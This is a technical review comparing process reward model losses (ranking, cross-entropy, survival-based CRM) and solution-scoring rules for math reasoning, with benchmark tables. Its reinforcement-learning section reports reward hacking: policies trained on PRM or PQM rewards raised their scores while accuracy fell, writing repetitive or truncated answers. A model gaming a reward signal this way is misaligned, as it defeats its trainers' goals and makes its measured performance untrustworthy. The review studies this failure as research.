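PQM's gains on GSM-Plus, a set of 2,400 altered grade-school problems, are smaller but more consistent. At a margin of 2 and with 128 solutions, PQM beat cross-entropy by 4.3, 3.5 and 1.6 points. It also guided a search over partial solutions better, by about 5 points on MATH500 for each of two smaller generators.

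Ranking the steps is not enough by itself to beat classification. With no margin, PQM got only 36.4% on MetaMath's solutions, well below the cross-entropy PRM's 42.0%, although Li and Li used somewhat less training data for this test. Margins of 2, 4 and 8 all gave about 44%, and a margin of 16 gave 39.2%. The benefit seems to come from the wide gap the margin creates at the first error, but a margin that is too large outweighs the order among the correct steps.

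The starting model matters at least as much as the loss. Li and Li also trained PQMs from two versions of Qwen2-Math-1.5B, one with instruction training and one without. On Llama's solutions, the PQM from the instruction-trained version reached 51.0% and the other reached 39.4%, a difference as large as the main gain they report for the ranking loss over classification. The ranking loss also did not make up for a shortage of labels. When Li and Li trained on half the data, both losses gave models that did worse on MetaMath's solutions than picking one at random.

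### What the later negatives contribute

With the flexible loss, Li and Li could vary how they used the steps after the first error without changing the solutions or labels. They compared three versions. The standard one includes all the later negatives but doesn't order them. The second adds a term for the order among wrong steps, and the third drops every step after the first error. In the worked example, the third version would keep step 4 in the denominator and remove steps 5 to 7.

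With a margin of 4 and 128 solutions, the results on MATH500 were:

| Wrong steps in the loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, unordered | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
| All, ordered | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 40.3 |
| First error only | 40.8 | 38.6 | 49.8 | 43.1 |

This comparison is the closest so far to a direct test of penalising the later negatives against dropping them, and the results are nearly even. Penalising them did better by 3.8 points on MetaMath's solutions, while dropping them did better by 1.2 and 1.6 points on the other two sets. Li and Li conclude that the later negatives have limited use. I think that is fair on average, but the results don't show that dropping them is better, and a designer who cared mainly about solutions like MetaMath's would have some reason to keep them.

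Removing the wrong steps after the first error also weakens the effect of the margin, which makes the two versions harder to compare. If four wrong steps have equal scores, leaving out three of them divides their contribution to the denominator by 4, which has the same effect as lowering the margin by about 1.4. The best margin for one version may therefore not be the best for the other. At a margin of 8, removing the later wrong steps scored 4.8 points higher than keeping them on Llama's solutions, but 3.6 points lower on MetaMath's. The results for smaller margins don't clarify the comparison, because Li and Li printed identical figures for margins 0 and 2 in all 15 cells of the first-error-only version, probably by a copying error.

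The labels also came from rollouts, and the Qwen team's experiments showed that hard rollout labels often place the first error too late. Some steps labeled as first errors in this test would then come after the actual first error, and some real errors would be among the positives. Human first-error labels could produce a different result.

The drop of about 3 points from ordering the wrong steps looks like the firmer finding, since it appears for all three generators. Li and Li take it as a sign of noise in the later labels. There may be a simpler explanation. For wrong steps $w_1, w_2, \dots$ in the order they appear, the printed formula adds

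$$-\log\frac{e^{Q_{w_t}}}{e^{Q_{w_1}}+\dots+e^{Q_{w_t}}}$$

for each wrong step after the first. This term gets smaller as the later step's score *rises*. If two wrong steps score −5 and then −6, as the theorem requires, the term is 1.31. If they score −6 and then −5, it is 0.31. The formula as printed therefore trains the reverse of the theorem's order.

The order in the formula may be a misprint. But if the code matches the formula, the experiment shows that a wrong order hurts and doesn't show whether the right one would help. The standard version may not need the extra term, since the scores of steps 4 to 7 in the worked example are already in the predicted order without it.

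### Later tests of the loss

Other researchers have since used PQM as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little stake in whether it beat cross-entropy. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) propose BiPRM, a PRM that reads each solution both forwards and backwards. In their induction example, a wrong guess at a formula looks harmless until it is checked against later steps. To show that reading backwards helps whatever the loss, they trained ordinary forward-reading PRMs from three starting models with cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's loss at a margin of 4. They tested these on Li and Li's pools of solutions.

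PQM's loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of the 18 best-of-N comparisons between forward-reading models. The averages suggest a different reading of that success:

| Loss | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.7% | 53.8% |
| Squared error | 32.2% | 56.4% |
| PQM's ranking loss | 32.2% | 56.8% |

Squared error gives every step its own target of 0 or 1, just as cross-entropy does, yet it did about as well as the ranking loss. So a loss could beat cross-entropy in these experiments without comparing steps with each other. Li and Li had found squared error worse than cross-entropy on the same labels, which suggests that how the losses compare depends on training details such as the learning rate.

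The large gain on Llama's solutions didn't reappear either. With a DeepSeek model of the same size as Li and Li's, cross-entropy reached 41.2% on 128 solutions and the ranking loss 42.4%. Li and Li reported 39.8% and 47.8% at the same margin.

Three other groups compared the losses on newer models. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, study a cheaper way of labelling steps, based on how much a step raises a model's probability for the right answer relative to wrong ones. As a side experiment, they trained with both losses on the same rollout labels. Jia and colleagues included PQM and a classifier trained on rollout labels among their baselines. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, retrained both kinds of model on Math-Shepherd's data. The table gives the cross-entropy or classification result first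 and PQM's second:

| Test | Size of PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 28.7 → 23.8 | 33.4% → 37.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 3 billion | 21.8 → 30.2 | – |
| Jia and colleagues | 7 billion | 27.8 → 38.1 | 53.8% → 52.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 billion | 27.7 → 37.9 | 45.4% → 44.0% |
| Zhang, Shan and colleagues | 3 and 8 billion | – | 51.6% → 52.2% |

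(The best-of-N figures are averages over different generators and values of N, so they are comparable only within a row.)

Outside the first row, the ranking loss improved F1 by 8 to 10 points and made little difference to best-of-N results. This is nearly the opposite of what Li and Li's presentation suggests, since they tested their method only by the solutions it selected or helped to find. But it fits the theory rather well, because the loss is built around a sharp drop at the first error, and ProcessBench measures whether a model can find that drop.

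The first row is the exception, with a lower F1 and a better best-of-N result. The threshold might explain part of the disagreement. As the worked example shows, a ranking loss doesn't reliably score correct steps above 0.5, so a threshold that suits a cross-entropy PRM could make a PQM look much worse than it is. The disagreement also varies with problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found a higher F1 with the ranking loss, while Jia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PQM did slightly worse than the classifier. Both results reversed on the three harder parts of ProcessBench.

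The evidence for PQM is most consistent in search, though the effect is small. In experiments by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, PQM guided a search over partial solutions better than the classifier in 20 of 24 comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. In their best-of-N tests, the two methods were about even, with PQM winning 10 of 20 comparisons, losing 9 and tying 1. Only the Llama-based PRMs had the same starting model in both sets of tests.

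### Comparing scores across solutions

Best-of-N compares whole solutions, but PQM's loss compares steps only within a single solution. Zhang, Shan and colleagues consider this a basic flaw. Adding the same number to every score in a solution doesn't change the order of its steps, so a score of −1 could mean different things in different solutions.

The argument is correct about the theorem's order among steps but too strong as a description of the loss, which also somewhat constrains the level of the scores. Li and Li fix $Q_0$ at 0, so the loss also compares every step with a fixed starting point. Subtracting 3 from all seven of PQM's scores in the worked example would preserve their order but raise the loss from 4.4 to 9.8, before dividing by the number of correct steps.

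The starting point also represents the chance of success before any step. This chance is the same for every solution to a given problem, but it differs between problems because some are much harder than others. The loss nevertheless sets the starting point to 0 for every problem. The objection should therefore matter less for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same question, than for deciding which solutions to trust across a set of problems.

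Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested the second case by mixing solutions to different problems and ranking them all by score. Their model put correct solutions nearer the top than PQM did, as one would expect from this analysis. But their model also differs from PQM in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed starting point.

Even within a problem, the common reference is imperfect. Li and Li print scores for four other attempts at $x = \sqrt{11-2x}+4$. One makes its first error in step 3, by simplifying to $x^2 - 10x + 21 = 0$, and PQM gives that step −1.28. Another is correct throughout and ends by rejecting the false root, but PQM gives its last step −1.41, lower than the first attempt's error. Selection would still be correct here, because the flawed attempt goes on to claim that no solution exists, and that last step scores −3.64. A designer who relies on the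 first error alone wouldn't have that later score to correct the ranking.

One remedy is to compare steps from different solutions during training. Li and Li show that their theorem extends to two solutions that share a correct opening and then diverge, one with a correct step and the other with a wrong one. The correct step should score above every step in the opening, and the wrong one far below the starting point. They didn't train on such pairs because the available data mostly treats each solution separately. PRM800K contains some of these pairs because its annotators rated alternatives to the same step, but they only allow comparisons between solutions with the same opening. Instead of ranking steps, Zhang, Shan and colleagues train the model to predict the probability that each step is the first to go wrong. This probability should have the same meaning in every solution.

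## Conditional reward modelling, where the first error is a single event in time

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, treats the first error as an event that happens at one step or not at all. Survival analysis, the statistical study of when events occur, treats a patient's first relapse the same way. Kan Ren worked on both CRM and *Deep Recurrent Survival Analysis* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2018), a method for predicting when events such as a customer's next visit will occur. CRM's formulas and all three of its losses match those in the 2018 paper.

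### The chance that a step is the first to fail

Let $z$ be the position of the first error in a solution with $T$ steps, with $z > T$ if there is none. CRM reads the prefix up to step $t$ and outputs

$$h(t) = \Pr(z = t \mid z \ge t),$$

the probability that step $t$ is wrong given that no earlier step was. Survival analysts call this the hazard. The solution gets past step 1 with probability $1-h(1)$, then past step 2 with probability $1-h(2)$, and so on. The probability that it gets through $t$ steps without an error is therefore

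$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

CRM uses $S(T)$, which covers the whole solution, as the solution's score. For the first error to fall on step $z$, the solution has to get through the first $z-1$ steps and then fail:

$$p(z) = h(z)\prod_{t<z}\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that first errors in solutions from 14 models were most common at steps 3 to 5. This describes $p$, which is easy to confuse with $h$. Step 4 isn't necessarily riskier than step 10, because fewer solutions reach step 10 without an error.

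### Dropping later steps as maximum likelihood

A maximum-likelihood method fits a model by making the observed data as probable as possible. If the annotator puts the first error at step $z$, the loss is the negative logarithm of $p(z)$:

$$-\log p(z) = -\sum_{t<z}\log\big(1-h(t)\big) - \log h(z).$$

Now write $r_t = 1-h(t)$ for the score of step $t$. For an error at step 4, the loss becomes

$$-\big[\log r_1 + \log r_2 + \log r_3 + \log(1-r_4)\big].$$

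This is the cross-entropy loss that OpenAI used, with the steps after the first error dropped. For a solution without errors, $-\log S(T)$ is also cross-entropy, with the label 1 on every step.

Dropping the steps after the first error from the loss saves labelling effort. If the goal is to predict where the first error falls, dropping them would be right even if they were already labelled. Once step 4 is wrong, none of steps 5 to 7 can be the first error, so they provide no evidence about $h(5)$, $h(6)$ or $h(7)$. For the same reason, a study of first relapses stops counting a patient as at risk after the relapse.

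The cross-entropy scores that Li and Li printed for the seven-step solution can illustrate this. Treating each score as $1-h(t)$ gives:

| Step | $h(t)$ | $S(t)$ | $p(t)$ | $\log(1-h(t))$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0.084 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.808 | 0.108 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.685 | 0.123 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.430 | 0.255 | −0.47 |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.251 | 0.179 | −0.54 |
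| 6 | 0.511 | 0.123 | 0.128 | −0.72 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.049 | 0.074 | −0.92 |

The likelihood of a first error at step 4 is $0.916 \times 0.882 \times 0.848 \times 0.372 \approx 0.255$. Its negative logarithm is 1.37, which matches the earlier total with the later steps dropped. Step 4 is also the most probable position for the first error, although thresholding the scores at 0.5 would have placed it at step 6.

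Li and Li's classifier learned from data in which every step after the first error had a negative label, so its score at step $t$ estimates $S(t)$, the probability that the whole prefix is correct, rather than a hazard. A PRM trained with those later steps dropped learns only from steps that follow a correct prefix, so its score estimates $1-h(t)$. The running product of $1-h(t)$ is $S(t)$. In theory, then, a solution's score should be the product of its step scores if training dropped the later steps, or simply the last step's score if training penalised them.

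The loss matches maximum likelihood exactly only if it sums the terms within each solution. Some training code averages them instead, which gives a step in a short solution more weight than a step in a long one.

### What CRM adds to the truncated loss

CRM has one loss for solutions with a correct final answer and two for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = -\log S(T), \qquad \mathcal{L}_z = -\log p(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_W = -\log\big(1-S(T)\big).$$

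$\mathcal{L}_S$ and $\mathcal{L}_z$ together are truncated cross-entropy. The new term is $\mathcal{L}_W$, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the solution failing at any step. With the scores above, $\mathcal{L}_W$ is only 0.05. It can never exceed $\mathcal{L}_z$, because failing at step 4 is one way of failing somewhere. It is redundant as a likelihood term, since a label that locates an error already implies that the solution contains one.

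$\mathcal{L}_W$ still changes the training. Its derivative with respect to the log-odds of $h(t)$ is $-h(t)\,S(T)/(1-S(T))$, so minimizing it raises the hazard of every step in a wrong solution. The effect is strong when the model gives the solution a high probability of being right and almost disappears once the model has found the error. Ren and colleagues included this loss because it also trains predictions for the period after the event. In the factoring problem from PRM800K, if the model missed the error in step 3, the loss would still raise the hazard at step 16, where the consequence is easier to see.

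The drawback is that $\mathcal{L}_W$ also raises the hazards of the correct steps before the error. $\mathcal{L}_z$ lowers them, with a gradient of $+h(t)$, but the gradient from $\mathcal{L}_W$ is larger whenever $S(T)$ is above 0.5. So if the model rates a wrong solution as probably correct, the combined loss at first raises the hazards of that solution's correct steps.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested how much the location of the error matters by applying $\mathcal{L}_z$ to only some of the wrong solutions. They used the resulting 3-billion-parameter models to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem:

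| Share of location labels used | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.2% | 47.6% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 56.6% |

Without any location labels, CRM did worse than a majority vote (44.8%) and an ORM (49.2%). A model can reduce $\mathcal{L}_W$ to nearly zero by raising the hazard at any one step, and nothing in the loss favours the right step. Jia and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a PRM on outcomes, using its highest error probability as the prediction for the whole solution. Their model gave meaningful predictions only at the last step. The same behaviour can't fully explain CRM's result, because a model that had simply turned into an ORM should have done as well as one.

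Nobody ran the opposite experiment, which would keep $\mathcal{L}_z$ and remove $\mathcal{L}_W$. Zhang, Shan and colleagues kept $\mathcal{L}_W$ throughout because, they argued, removing it would reduce the number of training samples. But in the full dataset every wrong solution also has a location label, so $\mathcal{L}_z$ would still cover all of them. Without this experiment, their results can't separate the effect of CRM's new loss from that of the truncated cross-entropy it contains.

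### From probabilities to step rewards

For reinforcement learning, CRM needs a reward for each step. Zhang, Shan and colleagues take it from potential-based reward shaping, a method that adds to each step's reward the change in some measure of progress, called the potential. They choose $\log S(t)$ as the potential, so the reward is

$$r_t = \log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

These rewards, listed in the last column of the table above, add up to −3.02, which is $\log S(7)$. A step with no chance of being the first error gets 0, and every other step gets a negative reward, so adding steps can't increase a solution's total reward.

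Reward shaping is attractive because a theorem guarantees that it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under the original reward. This guarantee is empty when CRM is the only source of reward, because the original reward is then zero everywhere and every behaviour is equally good under it. CRM's rewards are useful because they sum to $\log S(T)$. Training on them maximises the expected value of $\log S(T)$, and each step is penalised for exactly the loss in probability that it caused.

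The claim that CRM's scores are comparable across solutions rests on the same probabilities. Unlike a PQM score, $S(t)=0.7$ means a 70% chance of no error so far, whatever the problem. This is a good argument for using probabilities as scores, but it applies equally to a cross-entropy PRM trained without the steps after the first error. That PRM estimates the same hazards, and multiplying its scores gives the same $S(T)$.

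Comparability also depends on how accurate the hazards are. If a model gives every correct step a hazard of 0.02, a correct ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a correct forty-step solution scores 0.45.

### Selection and search

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained CRM and the other reward models on Math-Shepherd's data, starting from the same base models. For best-of-N, the solutions came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and N ranged from 8 to 128. They also tested beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps only the highest-scoring partial ones. The table gives the average over N for best-of-N, and the result with 100 samples for beam search. (Gaokao2023 is a set of Chinese university entrance exam questions.)

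| Test | Base of the reward model | PRM | PQM | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 54.7% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| Best-of-N, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| Best-of-N, GSM-Plus | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.4% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Best-of-N, GSM-Plus | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| Beam search, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.1% | 61.1% | 64.1% |
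| Beam search, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 41.3% | 41.0% |
| Beam search, Gaokao2023 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.8% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| Beam search, Gaokao2023 | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

CRM's gains in best-of-N are about a point, too small to mean much on 500 problems. Its results look better in beam search, where it came first in 21 of 24 settings and led by 3 to 5 points with the larger Qwen model. CRM also came first in 13 of 15 comparisons on biology, business, health, history and physics questions, after training on step labels from those fields.

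For best-of-N, the researchers scored solutions by $S(T)$ for CRM and by the lowest step score for the PRM and PQM, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the aggregation. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* comes closer to a fair test of the loss. Its PRM and its version of CRM learned from the same fifth of PRM800K, so both had labels only up to the first error. Averaged over solutions from six generators, the PRM's choices were correct 69.1% of the time and CRM's 72.1%. Because the likelihood part of the training is the same for both, the 3-point difference must come mostly from $\mathcal{L}_W$ or from the solution score, which was the last step's score for the PRM and presumably $S(T)$ for CRM.

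CRM's advantage in beam search didn't carry over to a comparison in which the same researchers gave both methods extra solutions with outcome labels. The PRM used each outcome label as the label for the solution's last step. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, this simple PRM beat CRM by 6.6 points on both MATH500 and Gaokao, and with a smaller one it led by about a point. The researchers were promoting a third method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either.

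### Reinforcement learning

Zhang, Shan and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems. They compared the reward models with rewards from checking the final answer and with PURE, which judges a step by the lowest reward still to come.

| Source of reward | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 71.6% | 36.9% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 36.6% |
| PURE, no checked answers | 76.0% | 42.2% |
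| CRM | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Checked answers only | 76.2% | 43.7% |
| CRM and checked answers | 80.4% | 49.7% |

CRM alone beat checked answers on all six benchmarks, which is impressive because it had no access to the correct answers to the training problems. The size of the lead is less certain. CRM solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, but only 10 when checked answers were added, which suggests a lot of noise. Without that benchmark, its average lead over checked answers falls from 4.9 points to 3.2.

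Training with CRM stayed stable, but training with the PRM and PQM led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without solving problems. Rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became repetitive. In one example, the model starts summing an arithmetic sequence and then writes "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over.

The form of the reward seems to matter for this. Replacing $\log(1-h)$ with $1-h$ lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 77.8% to 71.4%, and taking the logarithm of the PRM's scores also gave 71.4%. In both cases the responses became very short. This makes sense for the PRM, because if its score stays low after an error, the logarithm penalises the solution for that error again at every later step, and stopping early reduces the total penalty. The same reasoning doesn't explain the short responses with $1-h$, which is never negative and should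 favour longer solutions.

The likelihood by itself doesn't prevent reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K with the truncated loss and used it with PURE to train the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training collapsed within 50 iterations. CRM also did worse than training on checked answers alone in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, averaging 61.1% against 63.0%. Step scores served as rewards there only on problems for which every sampled answer was wrong. However, that paper used each model's step score directly as the reward, which for CRM probably means $S(t)$ and not $\log(1-h(t))$.

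### Solutions that recover

Because $S(t)$ is a product of numbers no greater than 1, it can never rise. CRM therefore assumes that a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong. Zhang and colleagues make this true by defining the event as entering a state from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, but the event is then no longer the first error. In the worked example, step 6 puts the right answer back within reach and only step 7 rules it out, so $z$ would be 7, not 4. Math-Shepherd's rollout labels roughly fit this definition because they estimate reachability. With human first-error labels, $S(T)$ is the probability that the solution has no errors, which may be well below the probability that its answer is right.

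The gap between these probabilities depends on the model that writes the solutions. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models answered correctly 96–99% of the time when their reasoning contained no detected failure. A high $S(T)$ is therefore good evidence of a right answer, but a low $S(T)$ is weaker evidence of a wrong one, because reasoning models recovered from 23% of detected failures on a set of visual puzzles.

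Models can recover much more often when someone else inserts the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B corrected in writing 82% of the errors inserted into its reasoning on MATH500 problems and 43% on grade-school problems. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family rarely corrected the grade-school errors in writing, but still gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases with the error left in place. An inserted error may be easier to notice than a model's own, so these rates probably overstate how often models recover from their own errors.

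*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite bias. It examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, and no response ever removed the faulty state. This result is weaker support for CRM's assumption than it appears, because a run that recovered would usually have succeeded and so wouldn't have been in the sample.

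*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests the assumption directly. Its model has a hazard $h(t)$ and also a repair probability $b(t)$, the chance that step $t$ fixes an existing error. The probability $G(t)$ that the solution is in a valid state after step $t$ is

$$G(t) = G(t-1)\big(1-h(t)\big) + \big(1-G(t-1)\big)\,b(t).$$

With $b(t)=0$, this is CRM's $S(t)$. In the coat example, step 2 contains an error and step 4 corrects it. If $h(2)=0.9$, $b(4)=0.9$ and all the other probabilities are zero, $S$ stays at 0.1 from step 2 to the end, while $G$ rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91$ at step 4.

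Setting the repair probability to zero throughout training and testing lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in best-of-N, 3.3 in beam search and 2.2 in reinforcement learning. It also lowered the ProcessBench score by 1.3 points, which is surprising because that test ends at the first error. This may be because the model learns partly from outcome labels. Without repair, a right answer trains the model to accept every step before it, including mistakes that the solution later fixed.

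These losses are modest, and repair accounts for only part of the gap between the two methods. Without repair, the new model still beat CRM by about 7 points in beam search when both had outcome labels.

The clearest failure came on solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which often revises its work. When CRM learned only from human first-error labels, the solutions it chose were correct 52.1% of the time, barely better than the 51.6% for a single solution. Adding outcome labels while keeping the no-recovery assumption raised this to 60.0%, and the model with repair reached 63.3%.

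## Comparisons of the minimum, the product and the last step

CRM scores a solution by $S(T)$ because its loss defines what every step score means. Most PRMs don't come with a rule for scoring whole solutions, so whoever runs best-of-N has to choose among the minimum, the product and the last step score. Published comparisons conflict on which works best. Differences in the training labels explain much of the conflict, but not all of it.

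### Which rule fits which labels

The training labels determine what a score estimates, and therefore how the scores should combine:

| Training labels | What the score of step $t$ estimates | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| First-error labels, later steps dropped | Step $t$ is correct, given no earlier error | Product |
| First-error labels, later steps penalised | Steps 1 to $t$ are all correct | Last step |
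| Soft rollout labels on every step | The final answer will be correct | Last step |

The first two rows follow from CRM's likelihood. With later steps dropped, the last score covers only the last step.

With later steps penalised, it already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. Each score is then $S(t)$, and the product of all $T$ of them is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} S(t) = \big(1-h(1)\big)^{T}\big(1-h(2)\big)^{T-1}\cdots\big(1-h(T)\big).$$

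In a seven-step solution, a doubt about step 1 counts seven times and a doubt about step 7 counts once.

With soft rollout labels, the last step's label is whether the answer is right, because nothing remains to be completed. The last score is therefore equivalent to an ORM's score. The earlier scores predict the same event from less of the solution, so multiplying the scores together makes little sense.

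The table doesn't include the minimum, but it has two advantages. With penalised labels, $S(t)$ can never rise, so in theory the minimum equals the last score. And if a PRM's scores are all too high or too low but still in the right order, ranking solutions by minimum gives the same result, whereas their ranking by product can change.

All this is reasoned from the training objective. It assumes accurate scores and test solutions that resemble the training data, so experiments could easily contradict it. Some rollout datasets also need a different rule. The Qwen team removed every step after the first one labelled 0. With hard labels, a score then estimates the probability that the right answer is still reachable after a step, given that it was reachable before that step, so the matching rule is again the product.

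### The worked example under each rule

The cross-entropy scores that Li and Li printed for the seven-step solution come from a PRM trained with later steps penalised. The table compares that solution with two invented ones:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.916, 0.882, 0.848, 0.628, 0.584, 0.489, 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.049 | 0.399 |
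| Early doubt | 0.70 seven times | 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.70 |
| Late doubt | 0.95 six times, then 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.331 | 0.45 |

For this PRM, the last score of 0.399 means a 40% chance that the worked example contains no error. The example does contain an error, but its low product of 0.049 doesn't show that the product is the better measure. The early-doubt solution has almost as low a product, even though the PRM gives it a 70% chance of being error-free. Its scores reflect doubt about step 1 and almost none about later steps. Ranking by the product puts this solution well below the late-doubt one, which has less than a 50% chance of being error-free according to the PRM.

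If the same scores had come from a PRM trained with later steps dropped, the product would be the right choice. The early-doubt solution would then contain seven separate 30% risks of error, so its chance of being error-free would be about 8%. The minimum of 0.70 would greatly overestimate that chance.

### Long solutions

Lightman and colleagues noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. Some penalty for length is justified, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong, but the penalty is too large when the PRM scores correct steps a little too low.

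Suppose a PRM gives every correct step 0.97. A correct solution with 30 steps has a product of 0.401. An eight-step solution with one wrong step, scored 0.50, has a product of $0.97^7 \times 0.50 = 0.404$, so the product ranks it above the correct solution. The minimum ranks them correctly, at 0.97 and 0.50. Formatting can also distort the product. If the PRM never scores a step above 0.98, spreading one line of algebra over three lines lowers the product by about 4%, even though the reasoning is the same.

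The minimum has its own bias against longer solutions, since more steps mean more chances of a stray low score. If a PRM wrongly scores 2% of correct steps below 0.5, and these mistakes are independent, the minimum falls below 0.5 for 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 55% of correct forty-step solutions. The last-step rule avoids this bias, but a single stray score on the last step can decide the result.

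Averaging the scores removes most of the dependence on length, but it also dilutes errors. A solution with nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 averages 0.86, so it ranks above a solution with ten steps at 0.80. That ranking is poor if one wrong step is enough to ruin the answer.

### Tests on first-error labels

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM with later steps dropped and tried four ways of scoring solutions. They combined the two aggregation rules with the two ways of counting neutral steps, and chose among 1,860 solutions per problem:

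| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The product had the highest accuracy, as the labels would suggest, but the best and worst results differ by only four problems out of 500. Counting neutral steps as negative lowered accuracy only with the product. That could be because each harmless restatement of the problem multiplied the score by another small number, but differences of one to four problems are too small to establish this. The comparison didn't include the last step.

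*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tested seven rules, including the last step and several kinds of average, on PRMs trained on the easier problems in PRM800K. The last step did rather poorly with these PRMs but much better with PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which fits the argument based on what the labels mean. However, the two groups of PRMs were also trained on different solutions and used to choose among different solutions.

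A third kind of model in the same study gives better evidence. The researchers trained it on both PRM800K's step labels and outcome labels, so that it scored the intermediate steps and, at the end, the correctness of the answer. The last-step rule worked much better for this model than for the plain PRM. The mixed training set was also larger, but more data alone wouldn't obviously favour the last-step rule over the others.

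In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended PRMs beyond mathematics to subjects such as law, biology and philosophy. They sampled solutions to college-level multiple-choice questions, used a larger language model, given the right answer, to mark the first bad step, and discarded all later steps. More than half of the 84,098 solutions in the resulting dataset are flawed, but fewer than 10% of the labelled steps are negative.

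In their tests, the minimum did better than the last step and the average. This fits the prediction that the last step is a poor choice when training drops the later steps. They didn't test the product, which should fit these labels best. They also compared the rules on the same questions they used for their main results, which may have given the minimum a small advantage.

Zeng and colleagues then used the minimum for every PRM, including Math-Shepherd's, which learned from rollouts. With 16 solutions per question, an unweighted majority vote reached 57.2% accuracy. Weighting the votes by PRM scores raised this to 57.7% with Math-Shepherd's PRM and 61.2% with VersaPRM. Another rule might have helped Math-Shepherd's PRM somewhat, but most of the gap between the two PRMs is more likely because Math-Shepherd's learned only from mathematics.

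Some evidence supports using the last step. The PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on PRM800K was competitive with this rule, but they didn't try another rule on the same scores, so the product might have done even better.

### Tests on rollout labels

The last step beats the minimum and the product most clearly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which studies how to use extra computation when answering a problem. They first trained a PRM on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's mistakes. They suspected that PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, differed too much from those of their own model, a version of Google's PaLM 2. So they sampled 16 solutions per question from that model, ran 16 rollouts from each step, and trained a PRM on the resulting soft labels with cross-entropy loss.

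On MATH problems, choosing answers by this PRM's last-step score worked better than using the minimum or the product of its step scores. Snell and colleagues believe that soft labels explain why their result differs from earlier ones. They cite Lightman and colleagues as finding the minimum best, but the product did slightly better in that study.

Using only the last score makes the PRM something like an ORM, but it still beat an ORM built on the same base model, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. Snell and colleagues suggest that the labels on earlier steps helped the model learn useful representations, even though its scores for those steps were not used for selection. The information in the soft labels may also have helped, because each label summarises 16 additional attempts at the problem.

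A weakness of the last-step rule is that adding a step can raise a solution's score, which cannot happen under the product or the minimum. When the PRM was used with this rule to guide a search, some of the solutions found ended in repetitive steps with little content.

In the Qwen study, Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about label meaning. They report that the last step did significantly better than the product or the minimum for several PRMs trained on rollouts, and that the opposite held for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed best-of-8 results are less clear-cut. For three publicly available PRMs trained on rollout labels, the product had the higher average:

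| PRM | Product, seven benchmarks | Last step, seven benchmarks | Product, without MMLU STEM | Last step, without MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 64.2% | 63.9% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

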